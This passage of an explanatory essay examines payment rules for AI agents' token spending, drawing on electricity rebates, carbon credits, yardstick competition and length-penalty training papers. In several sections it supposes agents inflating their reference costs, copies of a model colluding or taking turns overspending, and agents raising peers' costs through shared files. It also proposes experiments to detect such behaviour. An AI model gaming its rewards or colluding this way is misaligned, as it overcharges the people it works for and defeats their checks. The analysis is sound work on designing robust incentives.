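A later experiment in Texas suggests that a real response of roughly this size is plausible. *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Information and Pricing on Residential Electricity* (Burkhardt, Gillingham and Kopalle, 2019) found that higher prices at critical times reduced electricity use by 14%, and that air conditioning accounted for 74% of the reduction.

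*Go for the Silver?* tests how far estimates made without random assignment can be trusted by comparing several such methods with experimental results for household electricity pricing. It attributes the biases it finds to selection and spillover effects. It also points out that rebates are difficult to settle because the utility has to know how one household's use changed during one event. A randomised control group gives a reliable average for the whole group, but not the change for an individual household.

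A payer could combine the two by using the control group to set the total and individual references to divide it. In Anaheim, this would have scaled every rebate down to about a seventh. A household that inflated its reference would still have gained, but mostly at other households' expense. For a company with many agents, the same rule would limit the total bill but still give each agent a reason to inflate its reference.

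### Carbon credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, whose accounting rules counted HFC-23 as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide, a factory could earn carbon credits by destroying it. Reductions were measured against roughly what the factory would otherwise have released, so a factory that generated more waste gas could claim a larger reduction. The credits could be worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, or even to make the refrigerant.

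Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined three projects at two Russian sites. Each site had one plant that produced HFC-23 and one that produced SF6, another potent gas. The three projects together earned 54 million credits. Two of them began with safeguards against this incentive, taken from the rules for a parallel scheme in developing countries.

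In June 2011, the method for calculating these two projects' reductions changed. The new method dropped the safeguards and applied retroactively from January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, waste generation jumped to levels the plants had never reached before. The third project, which claimed credits back to 2008, never had safeguards, and its plant also generated far more waste gas than in the past.

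Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at the third project's plant rose from 2% of useful SF6 before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Most of the increase in waste at the four plants came from more waste per unit of product, not from growing sales.

Kollmuss and colleagues estimate the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards. In the terms used for agents, that share of the credited saving was the gap between the reference and what the plants would have released without the scheme. The rest was a real saving, because the plants did destroy the gas.

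Nobody assigned the rules at random, so this is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would give. But the timing is hard to explain otherwise, because the increase came in all four plants just when extra waste gas began to earn extra credits. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) reports that two plants in the scheme for developing countries produced less HFC-23 per unit of refrigerant while they couldn't claim credits, and more once they could again. Another plant stopped making refrigerant until it became eligible for credits.

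Changes to the records made the Russian projects harder to check. According to their original documents, the factories had already destroyed some HFC-23 before the scheme began. In 2011, both projects declared this inaccurate and claimed instead that the factories had destroyed none. A different auditor confirmed each version, and the second auditor did not notice that some monitoring reports showed more gas destroyed than generated.

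Checking the SF6 projects' claims against an independent record would have raised questions. The projects claimed to avoid 93 to 199 tonnes a year, but Russia's national inventory had reported total emissions of only 28 to 53 tonnes a year before the projects began. Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, notes that host countries issued 97% of the credits in this part of the Kyoto system without international oversight. A buyer of agent services could similarly compare the reference with the provider's old invoices, and should doubt a claimed saving that exceeds the whole earlier bill.

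The developing-country scheme moved in the opposite direction and revised its method in November 2011, after a UN panel confirmed that the method could overstate baseline emissions. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) had proposed basing the HFC-23 reference on an ambitious benchmark instead. The benchmark would be an external reference, since a plant couldn't raise it by producing more waste.

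### From factories and households to agents

The factory managers could read the rules and plan for credits that arrived months later. Ordinary training within an episode doesn't reward a model for such a plan, so the Russian record is weak evidence about what a model would learn by trial and error. It is more relevant to vendors, whose staff can plan, and to agents that know the payment rule and can remember earlier periods.

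The cost of padding also differs. Extra waste gas cost the factories little compared with the value of the credits. An agent doesn't pay for the tokens it wastes, but a buyer can write a contract that makes the vendor pay for them during the baseline period.

Agents are much easier to measure than households. The Anaheim utility couldn't observe the same family on the same hot afternoon with and without a rebate, but a developer can restore an agent's files and rerun the same task under different instructions. Repeating the comparison twenty times would show how much of the difference was noise.

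However, an unrewarded copy of an agent may have the same weights, and therefore the same dispositions, as the agent whose reference it sets. If a capable copy can infer what its token use is for, it might use more tokens to benefit the rewarded agent, whereas a household in a control group gains nothing from a neighbour's rebate. No experiment described here tests whether copies do this. A developer can reduce the risk by using an older version or a different model in place of the copy, though its costs will be a less exact guide to what the rewarded agent would have spent.

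## Peer benchmarks, and payments that make honest estimates worthwhile

A company that runs many agents on similar work can compare each agent's spending with that of the others instead of with that of an unrewarded copy. This needs no extra runs, but it fails if the agents do different work or act together. The company could also keep using each agent's own estimate and set a charge that is lowest when the estimate is accurate.

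### A reference taken from the others

*A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed peer benchmarks for regulated monopolies, which typically have little incentive to reduce their costs. Under these benchmarks, the price a firm receives depends on the costs of identical firms. In equilibrium, each firm cuts its costs by the socially efficient amount.

With $n$ agents, the reward for agent $i$ would be

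$$r_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C_j - C_i$$

An agent's own usage doesn't change its reference, so it loses one unit of reward for each unit it wastes. It also keeps the full reward for each unit it saves, now and later, so there is no ratchet effect. If a change makes every task cheaper, the reference falls too, because the peers' costs fall.

It is simpler to compare everyone with the average of the whole group, but that average includes the agent's own cost. One wasted unit then raises the agent's reference by $1/n$, and the reward shrinks to

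$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} C_j - C_i = \frac{n-1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} C_j - C_i\right)$$

With 20 agents, each still keeps 95% of what it saves, but with two it keeps only half. Harada and Yamauchi (2014), in *Yardstick Competition and Franchise Bidding*, find the same one-half share for two firms under Japanese transport regulation, which averages the costs of all firms. Each of the two firms therefore gains from cutting costs only if the effort costs it no more than half the saving.

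Including a firm's own costs in its reference does more damage when the payer relies on reported costs. Reporting an extra unit of cost raises the reference by $1/n$ and costs the firm nothing. Harada and Yamauchi show that a firm then does best to report high costs whatever the other firm reports. Leaving out the firm's own report removes the gain from lying but doesn't give the firm a reason to tell the truth.

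Suppose ten agents share one unrewarded baseline period, and their average spending becomes everyone's reference for the next four periods. At a discount factor of 0.9, a unit that an agent wastes in the baseline period earns it about 0.31 units of reward, compared with about 3.1 for a single agent with its own baseline. The agent still gains, because it loses no reward for waste in the baseline period. If the average leaves out the agent's own spending, the wasted unit earns it nothing.

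### Medicare's hospital rates

Shleifer pointed to a real scheme very similar to his own, the payments that Medicare, the American public health insurer, makes to hospitals. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) explains that Medicare reimbursed hospitals for their reasonable charges until 1983. It then began paying a flat rate per admission, based on the national average cost for the patient's diagnostic group. A hospital that treats a patient for less keeps the difference, and one hospital has little effect on the national average.

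According to research that Tangerås cites, the average stay of a Medicare patient fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that patients were sicker when they left. The new payments can't be credited with the whole drop, since the period begins three years before they did and the comparison has no control group. Critics feared that hospitals would discharge patients too early. A 1991 review found little direct evidence of worse care, but quality is hard to measure. Tangerås argues that a regulator should set incentives for cost and quality together.

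The scheme depends on comparing similar peers. Medicare adjusts its rates for local wages and for whether a hospital is urban or rural. A hospital could still gain by placing a patient in a more expensive diagnostic group, much as an agent could by exaggerating what its jobs involve.

Medicare has also moved from benchmarks based on past usage towards peer benchmarks. Its accountable care organisations are groups of doctors and hospitals that receive a share of any saving against a spending benchmark. Medicare at first based the benchmark on past spending for the organisation's own patients, and later blended in average spending in the region. If regional spending has a weight of one half, a saving today lowers the organisation's later benchmark by only half as much as under the original rule. But an organisation that was already cheaper than its region gets credit for a saving before it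 changes anything, while an expensive one starts at a disadvantage and may decline to take part.

Agents differ in the same way. Bai and colleagues found that token use on identical tasks varies widely between models, so a benchmark that pooled different models would mostly reward the choice of model. That may suit a buyer choosing between vendors, but a developer who wants each agent to improve needs peers that run on the same model, with tasks drawn at random from one queue.

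### When collusion pays

Peers can undermine the benchmark by coordinating, but only under some payment rules. If the payer deducts overspending, the rewards $r_i$ add up to zero, so ten agents that all double their token use earn the same total as before.

Agents can profit from colluding if they are rewarded for using less than their peers but not penalized for using more. For example, two agents that each need 100 units can take turns using 200. In each period, the one that uses 100 earns a reward of 100 and the other earns nothing. The payer buys 300 units instead of 200 and also pays 100 in rewards.

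Overstating costs together is also profitable when the price depends on reported costs, as it might for vendors of agent services. If each vendor receives the average of what its rivals say they spent, and all of them overstate their costs by 20%, each receives 20% more than if they had all reported honestly.

Chong and Huet (2006) studied this problem with two firms that know whether their common cost is high or low and a regulator that doesn't. If both firms report high costs, the regulator believes them. If the reports differ, it believes the lower one, and can reward the firm that made it or fine the other. In a repeated game, Chong and Huet found collusion harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the truthful firm. Harada and Yamauchi explain that a fine alone is weaker because a firm that breaks the agreement gains nothing by it.

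The reward for telling the truth may have to be large. Suppose each firm gains $u$ per period from lying together, and this gain ends as soon as one of them tells the truth. A firm will tell the truth only if the reward exceeds $u/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the discount factor. At $d = 0.9$, that is ten times the gain from one period of lying.

### Comparing samples of one model

In training, the peers are usually several answers that one model gives to the same question. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, sample eight answers and compare the length $C$ of each correct one with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the correct lengths. A correct answer earns

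$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{C - \mu}{s}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$, which is below 1, sets the weight of length. A wrong answer earns nothing, so any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures each answer's length against the shortest and longest answers in the group. The length reward for a correct answer falls linearly from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. Wrong answers can lose reward for length but can't gain any.

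*ShorterBetter* (Yi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses the length of the shortest correct answer as the target. An answer loses 0.001 for each token above or below the target, and a correct one earns a bonus of 1 or 2. Because the penalty has no limit, a correct answer 3,000 tokens longer than the target scores −1 even with the larger bonus, while a wrong answer of the target length scores 0.

*HMPO* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the median length of the correct answers as its benchmark. A correct answer shorter than the median earns between 0.8 and 1, and every other answer earns zero. If only one of ten answers to a hard question is correct, that answer is itself the median, so under the rule as written it earns zero, the same as the nine wrong ones.

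The table shows the reward each of four correct answers to one question would receive, using $\alpha = 0.2$ for Arora and Zanette's method and the larger bonus for ShorterBetter. For Kimi k1.5, it shows only the length part of the reward.

| Tokens | Arora and Zanette | Kimi k1.5 | ShorterBetter | HMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.96 | +0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | +0.17 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
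| 1,500 | 0.88 | −0.17 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.84 | −0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |

If all four answers gain 1,000 useless tokens, the only number that changes is one in the HMPO column, which falls from 1.00 to 0.97. Huang and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they designed HAPO to compare answers with a record instead. They object that a comparison within a batch may reward long answers if all the answers in it are long.

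The objection is right about the scores, but that doesn't mean training would make the answers longer. The model writes each answer without seeing the others, so an answer can't earn credit by making another one longer. Within the padded group, training still reinforces the shorter answers. If the reward is the average length of the other answers minus the answer's own length, it works like a simple length penalty, as it would with any reference that the answer can't change.

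The comparison can't detect waste that every sample shares. If all eight answers use 200 tokens to restate the question, no sample shows how leaving that out would change the reward. *ERR+* (2026), which also compares each answer with the group's mean length, sets its length signal to zero when all the lengths are equal. A fixed budget or HAPO's record doesn't solve this either, because equally long correct answers still all get an advantage of zero. Only a sample that happens to omit the restatement can teach the model to drop it. An external reference or a held-out estimate would at least let the developer see the waste.

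### How an answer can still affect its own score

Dividing by the standard deviation lets a long answer reduce its own penalty, because it increases the spread. Suppose seven correct answers use 1,000 tokens and the eighth uses more. Its standardised length is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whether it uses 2,000 tokens or 16,000, so the extra 14,000 tokens don't increase its penalty. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) makes the related objection that standardising reduces sensitivity to an answer's actual length, and puts the length directly into the reward instead.

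Group-relative training then standardises a second time, when it divides the rewards by their own spread. Arora and Zanette work out the effect for a question that the model always gets right. If the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer gets an advantage of

$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3}$$

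whatever $\alpha$ is. Reducing the weight of the length penalty doesn't weaken it on such questions. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, answers shortened quickly and accuracy dropped sharply. Their method leaves it out and simply subtracts the average reward of the other seven answers, which is Shleifer's rule of excluding a firm's own result.

A peer comparison can also discourage correct work. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, found that a correct answer could get a negative advantage just because it was longer than other correct ones. They prevent this by raising the advantage of every correct answer to at least a small positive value. DRPO, one of the methods compared in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), also prevents this by weighting correct answers only against each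 other.

### What these rewards saved

All four of these methods shortened answers without needing a supplied budget. With $\alpha = 0.1$, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH than before training and lost about 1% in accuracy. But answers to MATH and AIME problems also became shorter when Arora and Zanette trained with no length penalty. Compared with that run, a penalty with $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K and 22% on AIME 2024.

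Tan and colleagues also trained a version without their length reward. Across four mathematics tests, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 7,591 tokens before training, 7,263 after training without the length reward, and 4,656 with the full method. The full method therefore used 39% fewer tokens than the untrained model and 36% fewer than the version without the length reward, while accuracy was nearly the same in both trained versions (71.3% and 71.1%). For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the corresponding savings were 39% and 30%. The peer comparison explains only part of these savings, because the method also gives less credit to text that comes after the first correct answer.

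Yi and colleagues report answers 50% to 80% shorter. Zheng and colleagues report savings of 46%, 42% and 19% on models with 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, with average accuracy falling by less than a percentage point. Neither paper's main comparison includes a model rewarded only for correctness, so some of these savings might have appeared without a length reward. HMPO's results still show that a peer benchmark can work on models much larger than those in most such experiments.

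### Copies that share files, messages or reasoning

Deployed copies of a model can influence each other in ways that training samples can't. They may work in the same code, read the same memory file or send messages. One copy could leave a note telling the others to run every test three times, which would raise all their costs. If the payer deducts overspending, a copy that ignores the note earns more than one that follows it. If only savings count, the copies could profit by taking turns overspending, and they would need only a shared schedule to do so.

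Agents may not need messages to coordinate, because copies with the same weights and similar instructions will often reach the same conclusion. If they all use the same number of tokens, each one's cost equals its reference and its reward is zero, however many tokens they use. A copy that expected the others to match its choice would therefore have no reason to save. Whether current models reason this way about their copies is an empirical question. The training results above don't help answer it, because those models worked on one question at a time and had no peers.

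Chong and Huet's remedy also assumes that each firm wants its own profit. Copies of an AI agent might instead care about their combined reward. Suppose that when one copy lies and the other tells the truth, the truthful one receives a reward $A$ and the liar pays a fine $P$. Together they get $A - P$ in that case, $2u$ if both lie and zero if both tell the truth. No choice of $A$ and $P$ makes it best for the pair to both tell the truth. If $A - P$ is greater than $2u$, they do best by arranging for only one of them to lie.

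A peer benchmark also gives each agent an incentive to raise its peers' costs, which requires no cooperation. An agent that adds one unit to every peer's cost raises its own benchmark by one unit. Shared files make this possible, as they do with an unrewarded copy. Training cannot reward this behavior when agents are sampled independently, but it could when several agents are trained in one shared environment.

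An experimenter could test for collusion and sabotage by giving copies of an agent the same tasks under a peer-based reward, letting some share a message board and isolating the others. A third group would work without any reward, to show how many tokens the copies use when they have no incentive to pad. If the connected copies used more tokens than the other groups without doing better work, that would suggest collusion or sabotage, and their messages might show which. Developers could prevent much of this by keeping each copy's files separate or by taking the benchmark from another developer's agents.

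### Charging for the declared budget

A company with only one agent has no peers to compare it with, but may still want a cost estimate to plan its work. It can charge the agent for the budget it declares. Suppose the agent declares a budget $b$, pays 1 for each unit declared, gets back 0.5 for each unit it doesn't use, and pays 2 for each unit over budget. The table shows what the agent pays for a job that costs 100.

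| Declared budget | Charge for the declaration | Adjustment afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | +40 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 150 | −25 | 125 |

An agent loses 0.5 for each unit it overstates, because the refund is smaller than the charge, and 1 for each unit it understates, because the price of an overrun is higher than the charge. It therefore pays the least in total when its declaration is accurate. The rule also discourages waste, because an agent that declares and uses 200 pays 200. A penalty on the gap between estimate and cost would charge that agent nothing.

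The idea comes from Soviet planning. Weitzman's 1976 paper *The New Soviet Incentive Model* describes a bonus scheme that let a factory propose its own output target. A higher target brought a larger bonus. Each unit produced beyond the target added less to the bonus than raising the target by one unit would have, and each unit of shortfall took away more. A factory that knew what it could produce therefore earned the most by proposing that amount as its target.

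An agent rarely knows its cost exactly. Let $F(b)$ be the probability that the job costs no more than $b$. Declaring one more unit costs 1, returns 0.5 if the job comes in under budget and avoids a charge of 2 if it doesn't. The best declaration is where these balance:

$$1 - 0.5\,F(b) - 2\,\big(1 - F(b)\big) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F(b) = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So the agent declares a figure that it expects to stay within two times out of three. If a task is equally likely to take any number of tokens from 700 to 1,400, that figure is about 1,167. The developer can make the agent more or less cautious by changing the penalty for overruns. If the penalty is 1.5 per unit, the agent does best to declare its median cost. If it is 5.5, the agent does best to declare a figure that it will exceed only one time in ten. Over many runs, the developer can check whether the agent exceeds its declared figures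 as often as the penalty implies it should.

The rule would also reverse the effect of training in the earlier example of four correct answers that differ only in their declarations.

| Declared budget | Tokens used | Total charge | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | +0.90 |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,250 | −0.30 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | −1.51 |

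Training with this charge makes the two inflated declarations less likely. The developer would still have to reward correct work separately, since an agent that declares zero and does nothing is charged nothing. The rule also can't give a model the ability to predict its costs. Most current models underestimate their costs, so they would at first be charged for overruns.

### Where the charge stops working

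Once the agent has declared a budget, saving a token is worth only 0.5 to it. If an extra round of checking is worth 0.7 per token, the agent would skip it if every token were charged at 1, but will do it with declared tokens that it would otherwise return for 0.5. Its spending therefore drifts towards its forecast. A larger refund would reduce this drift, but would also reduce the penalty for overstating. With a refund of $\rho$ per unit, the agent keeps $\rho$ for each unit it saves after the declaration and loses $1-\rho$ for each unit it overstates. These add up to 1, so a developer can strengthen one incentive only by weakening the other.

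The agent also stops declaring honestly if its declaration affects later payments. Suppose this month's declared budget becomes next month's reference, and each unit of reference is worth 1 to the agent. At a discount factor of 0.9, declaring one more unit lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5 now and adds a discounted 0.9 next month, so the agent overstates. To prevent this, the developer would have to cut the refund below 0.1, which leaves the agent almost no reason to save after it has declared. Keeping declarations out of all later budgets and prices is simpler, though a company that collects honest cost estimates every month will be tempted to use them.

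### Self-reported baselines and random calls

Electricity companies face a similar problem when they pay customers to use less at peak times, as the Anaheim rebates did. Muthirayan and co-authors have proposed letting each customer report its own baseline, then selecting customers at random to cut their use. Selected customers earn a payment for using less than their reported baseline, while the others face a penalty if their actual use differs from it.

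A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Let $q$ be the probability of a call, $v$ the payment per unit saved and $k$ the penalty per unit of difference. Overstating the baseline by one unit gains $v$ if the call comes and costs $k$ if it doesn't, so honesty pays when

$$(1-q)\,k > q\,v$$

With calls one time in ten and a payment of 1 per unit, a penalty of just over 0.11 is enough.

A customer could also avoid the penalty by actually using the overstated amount whenever no call comes, but would have to pay for the extra electricity. An agent doesn't pay for its tokens unless the developer charges it. Like the penalty, that charge must exceed 0.11 per token in this example.

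The scheme suits electricity better than AI agents, because a grid needs customers to cut back during only a few hours of the year, whereas a developer usually wants savings on nearly every job. If the agent is called on to save in nine jobs out of ten, both the penalty and the charge per token have to exceed nine times the payment for a saved token. The developer would then do better to drop the declarations, give the remaining tenth of the jobs to an unrewarded copy, and use that copy's costs as a held-out estimate.
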